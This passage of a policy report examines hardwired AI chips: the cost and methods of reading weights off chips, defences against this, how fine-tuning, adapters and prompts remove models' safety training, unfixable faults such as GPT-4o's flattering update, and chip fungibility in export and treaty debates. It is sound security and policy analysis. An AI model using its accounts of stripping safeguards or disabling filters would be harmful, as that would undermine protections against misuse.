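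Published research is weak evidence about what states can do. The equipment for reading data out of chips costs millions of dollars, and its main users are national security agencies, defence contractors and specialized companies. A state laboratory that had copied a model from a chip would have no reason to publish the result.

### Cheap updates and easy reading

The design by Liu and colleagues is cheap to update, and would be easier to read than most chips, because older equipment prints the four upper layers that hold the weights. That equipment can make lines about 40 nanometres wide in a single exposure, while the most advanced machines can print lines of 13 nanometres. A microscope that needs four pixels across each line can use 10-nanometre pixels for the wider lines but needs pixels of about 3 nanometres for the narrower ones, or about nine times as many pixels for the same area.

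A laboratory would also reach the upper layers first, so it could photograph them without removing the much finer layers beneath. The shared lower layers are mostly one repeated block, which the laboratory would need to study only once. The 91-beam microscope would take about eight days to photograph the four weight layers on all 16 chips. The vertical connections between layers might need separate pictures, which would roughly double the time.

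The copier would also save work on each new version of the model, as the factory does. Liu and colleagues do not discuss whether putting the weights in these layers makes them easier to copy.

Putting the weights lower in the chip would make them harder to read. Good images of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wires above, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer, according to a figure cited in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015). But each chip in the set would then need its own expensive extreme ultraviolet masks, which all 16 chips now share, so the supplier would give up much of what makes the design affordable.

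### Defences

Encryption works well for weights in ordinary memory because the memory and the arithmetic are separate. The memory holds scrambled numbers, and the processor unscrambles them with a secret key just before using them, so someone who copies the memory without the key gets nothing useful. In a hardwired chip, the position of a wire encodes the weight, and the circuit computes with it directly. If the wires held scrambled weights, the chip would have to unscramble each one before multiplying. That would take either extra circuits for billions of weights or a shared unit that all the weights pass through, which would undo the main benefit of hardwiring.

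Encryption doesn't always protect a chip's design, even where it can be used. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip that loads its circuit design from outside memory each time it starts, and makers often encrypt the design. According to Karadağ and colleagues, researchers have recovered the keys by measuring power use or by optical methods, and have exploited mistakes in the security circuits.

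Camouflage makes different circuits look the same under a microscope, but *Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025) describes the resulting ambiguous picture as the starting point for further analysis and attacks. Camouflage is practical for a few hundred sensitive circuits. Protecting billions of weights would mean adding something misleading at a large share of them, and the wires in Liu and colleagues' design already fill up to 70% of the space in the densest parts of the layers that hold the weights. Hiding the weights in the doping, the atoms that the factory adds to the silicon to control how it conducts, might take less space. *Two Countermeasures* calls hidden changes of this kind extremely difficult to detect in practice, especially in large modern chips. Nobody has published a hardwired language model that stores its weights this way.

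Another approach, logic locking, makes a circuit work properly only with a secret key. In Liu and colleagues' design, the key could determine which weight value each region of a neuron uses. The wiring would then show which inputs share a weight but not what that weight is. However, there are only 16 possible values, and in most trained models small weights are much more common than large ones, so the number of inputs in each region would be a strong clue to its weight.

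A tamper-detecting cover can respond to an intrusion by erasing a secret key. It can't erase weights stored as wiring, which keeps its shape with the power off, so it would have to destroy the chip, like the enclosure that Scher and Thiergart discuss. No published test of such a cover on a hardwired AI chip is known. The cover would have to work on every chip, since a recipient with many copies can keep trying. A false alarm would also destroy a chip that a hospital or ministry was using.

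Splitting a model over many chips increases the work of reading out its weights only in proportion to the number of chips. A recipient who runs the whole model on its own hardware has all of those chips, which would be about 50 HC2s for a trillion-weight model. Splitting protects the weights better if the supplier keeps some of the chips and the recipient's chips send intermediate results to them. The recipient could then copy only part of the model, though it might train a replacement for the missing part if that part were small. But the recipient would need its link to the supplier for every token, and the supplier could cut it off at any time, much as with a cloud account.

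Hepp and colleagues also list restricted access to design files and photomasks as a defence, along with split manufacturing, in which different factories make different layers. Both address theft before delivery. The design files for the weight layers describe the entire model, so a thief at the factory or the mask maker could get the weights without examining a chip under a microscope. Split manufacturing would keep the weights from the factory that makes the lower layers, but not from the one that makes the upper layers or from anyone who takes apart the finished chip.

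### Compared with stealing a file

Stealing a model from a server takes much less work if the server is badly protected. At 4 bits per weight, a model the size of gpt-oss-120b is a 60 GB file, which would take eight minutes to copy over a 1-gigabit connection. A 2024 RAND study on protecting such files identifies 38 distinct ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The study considers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

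Nobody has published a price for reading the weights out of a hardwired chip. If it took 20 specialists two years at $200,000 a year each, plus $10 million of equipment, it would cost $18 million. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a state easily could, and it is far less than the billions of dollars that The Next Platform says it costs to train leading models. It would make little sense for a small model, because a country with the GPUs to use the stolen weights could probably train its own for less. After the first chip, reading another that stores weights the same way would cost much less.

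A remote hacker can't download weights from a chip's wiring, but the developer still has the original file on its servers. Sharing the chip therefore gives thieves a second way to get the weights. This most helps a state with weak hackers but a good semiconductor laboratory, since a state with excellent hackers may find the servers easier to attack, at least until developers secure them.

A company can repair a breached server and strengthen its defences, but it cannot improve the protection of a chip it has already delivered. The tools for reading chips also improve. The 331-beam microscope of 2019 captured images about eleven times as fast as the 61-beam one did in 2015. But the weights lose value as newer models appear, so a copy that takes two years to make may be of little use. A cautious supplier would hardwire only a model whose weights it would accept being published within a few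 years.

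## Do frozen weights make a model safer or harder to fix?

A recipient can misuse the model on a hardwired chip without copying the weights off it. Developers try to prevent misuse by training their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with a weapon. This training changes the model's weights, so anyone who can change them again can undo it. Nobody can change the weights in a hardwired chip, so the chip's holder cannot undo the training. The developer also cannot correct a fault found after the chip is made.

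### How easily fine-tuning removes safeguards

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how well the safeguards in open-weight models, which anyone can download, survive tampering. They used nine methods to attack 21 models with up to eight billion weights each. Eight of the methods were forms of fine-tuning, and two of those used only harmless data, to imitate a company adapting a model for ordinary work. With 40 settings for each model and method, they ran about 7,500 trials. They then gave the altered models harmful requests and scored each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They discarded any setting that lowered a model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by more than a tenth, because a model that performs poorly is little use to an attacker.

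Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one attack. The average score was 0.82 after fine-tuning all the weights on harmful examples and 0.81 after training only a LoRA adapter. In a smaller trial with larger models, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 after adapter training on 64 examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though much less. Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the model in Taalas's HC1, averaged 0.35 after the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning and 0.85 after the malicious attacks.

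Some researchers have trained models to resist this kind of tampering, with little success so far. Hossain and colleagues tried seven published defences, and none withstood full-strength attacks. TAR did best. The version its inventors released lowered the worst score for Llama 3 8B by 0.12, but the model's result on the knowledge test fell from about 0.45 to 0.18, partly because it stopped answering in the requested format.

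### What freezing the weights prevents

Hardwiring blocks fine-tuning of the main weights, however many examples the holder has. On a chip that accepts no adapters, it also prevents accidental damage from fine-tuning, such as a health ministry weakening the safeguards while teaching the model local medical terms. Tampering by outsiders becomes harder too. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that open models often pass through many parties, any of which could insert harmful behaviour. A hardwired model goes straight from the factory to the user, and all chips of one version have the same weights, so safety tests on one chip apply to the others.

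Frozen weights stop a chip's holder from removing a model's safeguards only if the holder has no other copy of the model. Anyone with a GPU can download Llama 3.1 8B and remove its safeguards, so freezing that model in the HC1 doesn't stop them. A secret model is protected as long as nobody reads its weights off the chip.

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives a rough measure of how much freezing a model's weights could limit misuse. In tests on three sets of harmful requests, the unaltered Llama 3.1 8B complied with 5% to 13% of them. A text-only attack raised this to between 10% and 20%, while editing the weights raised it to between 85% and 97%. The comparison exaggerates the benefit of freezing, because the text attack used one simple fixed phrase, while the weight-editing attack counted as a success if any of 96 edited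 versions of the model complied. A fairer test would probably still show a large gap, so a chip that accepted no adapters would make misuse noticeably harder.

### Ways around the protection

The HC1 accepts adapters, which remove most of this benefit. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, an attacker who could train only an adapter did almost as well as one who could change every weight. *TOM* (2026), a design for another ROM-based chip, calls LoRA, a type of adapter, "a conceptually ideal partner" for such hardware because it leaves the main weights untouched. The HC1's small SRAM might limit adapter size, but The Kaitchup says large adapters can be added on top of the fixed weights.

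As Bajic describes the HC1, loading an adapter is part of the chip's ordinary use. *AI baked into silicon*, a 2026 essay on the HC1, argues instead that someone would have to hack the adapter memory to remove the chip's safeguards, and that this would be harder than fine-tuning a downloaded model. That would be true of a chip that accepted only adapters signed by its supplier.

Prompts that defeat safeguards still work when the weights are frozen. Casper and colleagues note that both open and closed models are vulnerable to them, and freezing the weights does not change how a model responds to text. The holder of a chip can also try as many prompts as it likes. At 17,000 tokens per second, the HC1 would need about half a minute to write 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each. A company that runs the model on its own servers could notice a customer doing this and close the account, but only the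 holder sees the output of a chip in its own building.

A hardwired chip makes misuse easier than a downloaded model does in some ways and harder in others. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because running and fine-tuning those models takes a lot of computing power. A hardwired chip removes that obstacle because it comes with the computing power to run its model. But each misuser needs a physical chip, whereas a file can spread to millions of people at almost no cost. *AI baked into silicon* adds that the cheapest and most widespread chips will hold the least capable models, which are unlikely to help anyone make a dangerous pathogen. The essay treats disinformation as the greater concern, since a few thousand cheap devices could write a great deal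 of it.

### Faults that stay in the weights

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. Someone using the downloaded model can replace the file if OpenAI publishes a better one, but someone using Liu and colleagues' hardwired version would need new chips.

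A dangerous capability is harder to correct than an unwanted tendency. According to Casper and colleagues, developers find it hard to remove something a model has learned, even when they can change every weight. Sometimes a capability is unknown at release, and a user discovers it later with a better prompt or a new tool. If the model were hardwired into a chip, the developer could warn people about the capability but could not try to remove it.

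The model also becomes outdated, even if nothing is wrong with it. The HC1's weights contain nothing about changes to drug guidelines or tax law since mid-2024. A user can put newer information in the prompt, but that information shares the chip's small memory with the conversation.

### The iPhone flaw that Apple could not patch

iPhones have had a well-documented fault in unchangeable memory. The first code that an iPhone's processor runs is in read-only memory called the boot ROM, and it checks that the software it loads next comes from Apple. In September 2019, a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, a way of exploiting a flaw in that code. It worked on every iPhone from the 4S to the X, and MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) put the total at hundreds of millions of devices. Apple couldn't send out a fix, because software updates can't rewrite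 the boot ROM. In an advisory for the CERT Coordination Center, an American organization that tracks security flaws, Hatleback, Dormann and Manion concluded that only replacing the device guaranteed immunity.

The damage was limited. An attacker had to connect the phone to a computer while the phone was starting up, and restarting it undid the changes. Without the owner's passcode or fingerprint, the attacker couldn't reach the most sensitive data, which a separate security processor protects. Apple could also keep updating all the software that runs after the boot ROM.

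Most of these limits would not apply to a hardwired AI model. The person holding the chip always has physical access to it, and may be the person the safeguards are meant to stop. A fault in the weights can also affect ordinary conversations, without any special equipment, and an AI chip has much less software between the fault and the user that can be updated.

Permanent flaws can also remain a problem for a long time, and attackers can find new uses for them. Attackers later used checkm8 to get past the security chips in some Macs, according to TechSpot. In 2026 a group called Paradigm Shift published a similar flaw, usbliter8, in the next two generations of iPhone processor, the A12 and A13. Unlike with checkm8, altered software survives a restart. The iPhone 11, which has the A13, was still due to receive Apple's updates for at least another year. Apple corrected the hardware from the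 A14 onwards, and PhoneArena's *Two more legacy iPhone processors are affected* reports that Paradigm Shift considers a newer phone the only way around the problem. Taalas could correct a model in the same way, by building better weights into its next chips, but the old chips would keep the fault.

### Partial remedies

Most remedies other than replacement depend on the holder's cooperation. So they can work for faults the holder wants to fix, such as wrong medical advice, but not for capabilities the holder wants to keep, such as help with cyberattacks.

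A supplier could change the model's behaviour by sending out a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested something even smaller, a learned prefix that goes in front of every input. The prefix added 0.003% to the size of LLaMA-2, an older Meta model, yet it reduced toxic and biased answers and improved refusals about as much as moving to a model with stronger safety training. For the version with seven billion weights, 0.003% is about 210,000 numbers, enough to represent about 50 tokens. A hardwired chip could use such a prefix if it accepted lists of numbers as input as well as ordinary tokens.

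Adapters can also add information. Sakana AI's *Instant LLM Updates with Doc-to-LoRA and Text-to-LoRA* describes a second network that produces an adapter from a document, without new training for each document. But each adapter leaves less of the chip's SRAM for the conversation.

An adapter leaves the main weights unchanged, so a dangerous capability would still be available to anyone who removed the adapter. Adapters from other sources can also contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) defends against backdoors by correcting the model's intermediate results as it runs, without changing the main weights or the adapter. A hardwired chip could use this method only if its designers had given software access to those results.

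The chip's holder decides whether to use a corrected adapter, unless the chip runs only with an adapter signed by the supplier. Such a chip would have to reload the adapter at every start if it keeps it in SRAM, which loses its contents when the power goes off, and it could check the signature each time. It would also need a permanent record of the oldest version it may accept, or the holder could keep loading the uncorrected adapter.

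**Filters.** A filter is a separate program that checks requests and answers and blocks the harmful ones. Its owner can update it in minutes to block a newly discovered type of harmful request, without changing the model. But filters only block text, so they can't correct a wrong answer or bring the model up to date. A filter normally runs on the computer that the chip is plugged into, which the holder controls, and Casper and colleagues describe such tools as trivial to disable for anyone with access to the model. The supplier could build the filter into the chip's circuits instead, but then nobody could update it either.

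**Expiry and licensing.** A chip could stop working after a set time or amount of use. The supplier might include a row of fuses that the chip burns out one by one as it generates text, since nobody can reset a burned fuse. Or the chip could require a new signed code from the supplier every month. Both methods limit how long a faulty model stays in use, though they don't repair it, and a monthly code also lets the supplier shut chips down early. The supplier would control the remedy, which a recipient may find hard to accept if its clinics depend on the chips. The supplier would also have to get the checking circuits right the first time. If the code that checks licences were in read-only memory, a flaw in it would be as permanent as checkm8, and the holder would have a strong reason to exploit it.

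A fault in frozen weights can be removed only by replacing the chips, and the old chips keep the fault until they are returned or destroyed. Replacement is simple, because the HC1 is a card that plugs into an ordinary server. The supplier knows how many chips it made, so it can tell how many are still missing, but the holder decides whether to return them. A ministry would probably want to keep the old chips running until the new ones arrived, which would take more than two months even on Taalas's schedule. The Next Platform suggests that a customer might order from a few hundred thousand to a few million chips, and a recall on that scale would almost certainly miss some.

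### Compared with hosted models and downloadable weights

A hosted model runs on its developer's servers, and customers reach it over the internet.

| | Hosted model | Downloadable weights | Hardwired chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the main weights | The host | Anyone with a copy | Nobody |
| How a correction reaches users | The host replaces the model for everyone, within a day if the correction is ready | Each user decides whether to install it | The supplier makes and delivers new chips |
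| Who can see how people use it | The host | Whoever runs the copy | The chip's holder |
| Whether the supplier can withdraw it | Yes, by closing access | No, because existing copies keep working | Only by getting the chips back, or through a built-in expiry |
| How far it can spread | No further than the host allows | Without limit | To as many users as there are chips |

The US Military Academy's Combating Terrorism Center also stresses that a closed model's developer can update or withdraw it and see how it is used, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight file. For a supplier worried about misuse, a hosted model is therefore safer than either chips or downloadable weights. Chips that don't accept adapters come second if the model is secret, since they are harder to tamper with than a file and software cannot copy them. For a recipient worried about errors, downloadable weights are better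 than chips, because the recipient can correct the model or install someone else's correction. The HC1 has some disadvantages of both, because it accepts adapters that can remove safeguards but can't accept better main weights.

Suppliers therefore need to do most of their safety work before manufacturing. Tse and colleagues argue that developers of open models should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before release, because they can't rely on controlling the model afterwards. The same reasoning applies to chips. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses. A supplier could host a model for several months, fix the problems users found, and then hardwire it. This would catch some faults, but the model would be several months older when the chips arrived.

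Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Casper and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons and made them more resistant to later tampering. One method used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering did not work in one test on gpt-oss, and it may work poorly for hacking, where attack and defence use much the same knowledge. It still suits a hardwired chip better than refusals do, because neither a clever prompt nor an adapter that removes refusals can bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. Someone with the chip would have to supply the missing material, either by training an adapter on it or by fitting it into the prompt.

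## Do inference-only chips free other chips for training?

A recipient can use a shared chip exactly as the supplier intends and still train more models because of it. Suppose a government runs an AI assistant for its tax office on GPUs. If another state gives it chips that only run models, the government can move the assistant onto those chips and use the GPUs for training. Economists call a resource fungible when a gift for one purpose lets the recipient shift its own resources to another. No limit built into the shared chip can prevent this, because the training happens on other chips.

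### How many GPUs a gift releases

A short formula gives the size of the effect:

GPUs released = the smaller of G × (1 − d) and I

G is the size of the gift, measured as the number of the recipient's own GPUs needed to do the same inference work. I is the number of GPUs the recipient now uses for inference, which is the most it could free for training. The variable d is the share of the gift used for inference that the recipient would not have done without it.

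Take a state with 100,000 GPUs, of which 60,000 run models and 40,000 train them. It receives inference chips worth 50,000 GPUs.

| Share of the gift that meets new demand | GPUs released | GPUs available for training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 90,000 |
| Half | 25,000 | 65,000 |
| All | 0 | 40,000 |

A state with no GPUs has none to free for training, however much demand it has for inference. A gift of inference-only chips therefore leaves its training capacity at zero, apart from any training it manages to do on the donated chips.

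A government counts as having no GPUs only if it also rents none. One that rents 5,000 GPUs abroad to run models could keep the contract and train on them once the donated inference-only chips arrive. It could also cancel the contract and spend the savings on its own GPUs, if export rules allow. The Institute for Security and Technology expects a similar shift in China, where companies that can buy more H200s may rent less from American clouds, because owned chips can be cheaper and less exposed to changes in policy.

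The proportional gain is largest for a state with a modest stock of GPUs that mostly run models. Suppose a state has 3,000 GPUs as good as the H800, all running inference, and receives chips that can take over that work. It could then use all 3,000 GPUs for training. With DeepSeek's skill and data, it could complete V3's pre-training in about 37 days.

The hardest quantity to estimate is d, because it depends on what the recipient would have done without the chips. A ministry may use donated chips to run a new medical advice line, which looks like new demand. But if the ministry had already planned to run the line on its own GPUs, the donated chips still free those GPUs. Tracking how the chips are used after delivery therefore isn't enough to estimate how many GPUs they freed.

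### How much computing runs models

The upper limit, I, depends on how a recipient divides its computing between training and inference. Published figures for this split cover companies, and no comparable figures are known for a whole country.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that OpenAI split its computing roughly evenly in 2025 between inference and research and development (R&D), which includes training. In 2024 a larger share went to R&D. For three other developers, Epoch AI compares spending instead. The last column below shows how much a company's R&D computing could grow if shared chips took over all its inference and it moved everything it saved into R&D.

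| Company and period | R&D computing | Inference computing | Largest possible rise in R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 66% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 27% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

By the same reasoning, OpenAI could have doubled its R&D computing. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese companies that went public in January 2026, so their figures come from the documents they had to publish. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative. Anthropic's own filing covers the first half of 2026, when it spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026)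 reports that most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

These shares make the effect look small for companies like Z.ai, which had few paying customers at the time. But R&D also includes inference. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D computing in 2024 went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models, and synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. Writing that text is inference, and a shared chip that accepts any weights could do it. A recipient that develops its own models could therefore free more chips for training than its customer traffic suggests.

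Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect that such a recipient would use only part of the gain for training. A developer can get better results either by training a model for longer or by letting the finished model do more work on each question, so it should spend similar amounts of compute on both. If the state in the worked example kept its 60:40 division after the gift, it would use 90,000 of its 150,000 GPU-equivalents for inference and 60,000 for training. The gift would then free 20,000 GPUs for training, and additional inference would use the other 60% of the gift.

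A country's total AI computing also includes a lot of work that language-model chips can't take over. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, open models, image and audio generation, robotics, and the recommender systems that choose advertisements and posts. Outside estimates put recommender systems at about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. An official who counted all of a country's inference GPUs as replaceable would overestimate how many a gift of language-model chips could free for training.

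### The argument over the H20

The most developed version of this debate concerns Nvidia's H20, which suits inference far better than training. In 2025, before Washington temporarily halted sales, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 1.3 million H20s for over $16 billion, according to *The H20 Problem* by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wanted the government to block the order.

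IFP mainly argues that inference chips matter in their own right. Developers use them to generate synthetic data and for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks through inference and its scored answers become training input. Reasoning models also give better answers when they use more computing per question. AI Frontiers' *Exporting H20 Chips to China Undermines America’s AI Edge* argues much the same.

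Opponents also argue that H20s free up better chips for training. As Leicht puts it in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports*, some smuggled training chips in China have to run models, and imported H20s would take over that work. The chips' specifications suggest that this could matter far more than training on the H20s directly. An H20 does about 0.15 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100, but IFP puts it 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. One H20 could therefore add up to eight times as much to a training run by taking over an H100's inference work as by joining the run itself. The gain would be smaller if the H100 were serving many users in bulk, because the H20 would then replace less of it.

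The H20's effect on training also depends on which GPUs it frees. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, Chinese companies rushed to buy GPUs in 2023 and left many of them scattered across sites, in groups too small or too poorly connected to train a leading model. Those GPUs can still run models, and a GPU one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of the current generation's inference performance. Companies can therefore use the scattered GPUs to serve customers and keep their best chips for development.

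Somala offers this as a reason to take inference seriously and ban the H20, but it also weakens the displacement argument. If companies have already moved their inference onto their worst GPUs, the next H20 frees one of those rather than an H100 in a large cluster. The formula counts GPUs without adjusting for their quality, so it exaggerates the gain for a recipient that already runs inference on its worst chips. There is no public figure for how many good GPUs in China were still running models when the H20s arrived, and no known published measurement of how many moved to training afterwards.

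Supporters of sales mostly don't deny that chips can replace one another. Leicht, who sets out the best case for sales without endorsing it, argues that the disagreement is over what it would take to prevent this. Preventing it would require limiting China's total computing power. Because China plans to use AI throughout its economy, such a limit would restrain its growth in general, whereas American officials had said they wanted only to slow the most sensitive technology. China might respond by restricting exports of rare materials or starting a state-run AI programme, and an American government that thinks it is winning has little reason to risk that.

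Supporters add that Chinese companies running Nvidia's chips are slower to build Chinese chips and software that work together. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* reports the Trump administration's argument that without H20 sales, the Chinese market would go to Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress* reports Nvidia's claim that the controls only harmed American leadership. Nvidia has billions of dollars of sales at stake, so its view is weak evidence on its own.

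The ability to swap one chip for another also weakens the case for selling these chips to China. Leicht points out that every H20 running a model in China frees a comparable Huawei chip, which China could sell abroad in competition with American ones. Beijing also doesn't have to let imports displace Chinese chips. The Institute for Security and Technology cites reports that Beijing has approved some foreign chips only for companies that also buy a minimum number of domestic ones.

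The supplier faces the same kind of trade-off in production. IFP notes that Nvidia can sell every chip it can make, so capacity used for H20s can't be used to make chips for American buyers. A state that gave away inference chips would also give up some chips of its own, unless it made the inference chips on production lines with spare capacity.

### What foreign aid does to a government's budget

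If a donor pays for a school that the government would have built anyway, the donor has in effect paid for whatever the government does with the money it saved. Economists have tried for decades to measure how often this happens, and their results vary widely.

Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, found that governments receiving cheap loans for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending in those sectors. Only loans for transport and communication raised spending in the sector by their full amount. In studies of single countries in the early 1990s, Howard Pack and Janet Rothenberg Pack found that aid to Indonesia mostly went where donors intended, while much of the aid to the Dominican Republic ended up reducing the deficit and servicing debt.

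Comparisons like these are hard to interpret, because donors often give more to a sector just when a government's own plans for it are changing. Stronger evidence comes from Gavi, which pays for vaccines in countries whose income per person is below a fixed threshold. Dykstra, Glassman and colleagues (2019) compared countries just below the threshold with those just above it, which should be alike in most other ways. For cheap, existing vaccines, Gavi's money displaced other immunization efforts and did not raise vaccination rates. For some newer, more expensive vaccines, it raised vaccination rates substantially, though the estimates were less certain.

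The same distinction should hold for chips. Inference-only chips should free GPUs when the recipient would otherwise have used them to run the same service, such as a tax assistant, just as some governments would have bought the cheap vaccine anyway. They should free none when the recipient couldn't have afforded any AI service, like a government that would have gone without the expensive vaccine. Suppliers could therefore expect the chips to free few GPUs in the poorest countries and many in countries with an AI industry.

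Some aid money stays in the sector donors meant it for, which economists call the flypaper effect. In Vietnam, van de Walle and Mu (2007) found that a World Bank project to repair rural roads led to fewer extra repairs than intended, but that local governments built more new roads, so most of the money stayed in roads. Something similar could happen if a health ministry received inference-only chips and kept its old GPUs for other health services. This is less likely in an AI company or a national laboratory, where engineers can reassign a cluster from serving customers to training within hours and researchers are usually short of GPUs.

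### India's uranium

In 2005 the United States offered India civilian nuclear cooperation, although India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India agreed to place 14 of its 22 power reactors, counting those under construction, under international inspection, but not the other eight. In return, it could import fuel for the inspected reactors. Critics objected that these imports would free India's own uranium for bombs.

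The critics had support from within India. The strategist K. Subrahmanyam wrote in 2005 that India should classify as many reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported fuel and save its own uranium for weapons. *Fissile Materials in South Asia* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006) estimated that India mined roughly 300 tonnes of uranium a year, while its uninspected reactors and weapons programme needed about 475. India was covering the difference from stocks, so on these figures uranium was scarce.

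Ashley Tellis, an American analyst who supported the deal, replied in *Atoms for War?* (2006) that India had about 78,000 tonnes of uranium in the ground, far more than its reactors and weapons would need over their lifetimes. The shortage came from slow mining and milling, which India was already expanding. He thought India's arsenal was small because its governments had chosen to keep it small, so imported fuel would not change its size.

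The two sides were measuring different things. Imported fuel can relieve a current shortage even if there is plenty of uranium still in the ground, but it speeds up weapons production only if a lack of uranium was holding production back. Congress took the objection seriously enough to require yearly reports on whether imported uranium had affected India's production of weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated India's arsenal at 60 to 70 warheads in 2009 and about 180 in 2025, an increase of about seven a year. That is not a rapid buildup, but these figures can't be used to tell how many warheads India would have built without the imports.

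Whether a gift of inference-only chips leads to more AI training depends on what the recipient lacks. A state whose training is held back by a shortage of GPUs will use every GPU the gift frees for training. A state that lacks engineers, data or electricity may leave the freed GPUs idle or use them to run more models. Chinese developers are short of GPUs. IFP reports that DeepSeek's chief executive said money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

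### Chips that run one model

Unlike a programmable inference accelerator, a hardwired chip can release a GPU only if the GPU was doing work that the chip's built-in model can do well enough. In the formula, I then covers only those GPUs. If the built-in model suits a tenth of the inference work in the 100,000-GPU state, the gift can release at most 6,000 GPUs, even if it is nominally equivalent to 50,000, and training capacity rises from 40,000 to no more than 46,000.

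To free a tenth of the GPUs, inference-only chips must take over the work of a tenth of the GPUs, not just a tenth of the requests. Small models handle many simple requests on few GPUs, so moving those requests to inference-only chips frees little hardware. The large models that programmers and researchers use occupy most of the GPUs, and these users are the least likely to accept an older model with a short context window. As the model built into the chips ages, the chips can also replace fewer GPUs, and work that moves back to GPUs leaves fewer for training.

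Hardwired chips are also less useful for reinforcement learning. The model being trained changes after every update, so the chips that generate its next attempts have to load the new weights. A Groq or Cerebras system can do that while GPUs calculate the updates, so it can take part in the training run. A hardwired chip can generate attempts only from its own fixed model.

An inference-only chip can still generate synthetic training data. At 17,000 tokens per second, one HC1 produces about 1.5 billion tokens a day, so a hundred of them would need about 100 days to generate as much text as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Text from an eight-billion-weight model would be poor material for training a better one. Text from a hardwired frontier model would be much more useful, and the supplier would have no way to see that it was being used for training.

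## Could these chips be the benefit in an international agreement?

A state that gives these chips away can't control what the recipient does with the GPUs they free up. In an agreement, the recipient could accept limits on training, including on its own GPUs, in return for chips to run AI in its hospitals, schools and offices. Nuclear diplomacy has relied on a similar exchange since the 1950s.

### The nuclear bargain

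In his Atoms for Peace speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower said the United States would promote peaceful uses of nuclear technology while working to limit its dangers. The speech led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear facilities. In return, the treaty's members promised to share civilian technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

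The closest nuclear precedent for offering chips that can't train is a 1994 deal with North Korea. The country agreed to freeze reactors that were well suited to making plutonium for bombs. In return, the United States and its partners agreed to build two light-water reactors, which are much less convenient for that purpose. The deal collapsed after 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and nobody finished either reactor. Light-water reactors could not block a separate route to a bomb, and chips that can't train likewise could not stop a recipient from training models on other chips.

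Several writers have adapted the nuclear bargain to AI. The legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe calls his version Chips for Peace. In an interview with Lawfare, a national security website, he described its three parts as safety regulation, benefit sharing and non-proliferation.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes the Secure Chips Agreement in more detail. Its members would not export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to a state unless an international agency had certified that state's AI regulation. A certified state could buy the best chips available and train models on them under supervision. The benefit in this proposal is therefore the ability to train, which inference-only chips would not provide.

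*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's November 2025 draft, also relies on ordinary chips under supervision. Members would have to keep any group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared facility open to inspectors. They could normally buy chips from one another but would normally refuse to sell them to outsiders. This access is meant as an incentive to join.

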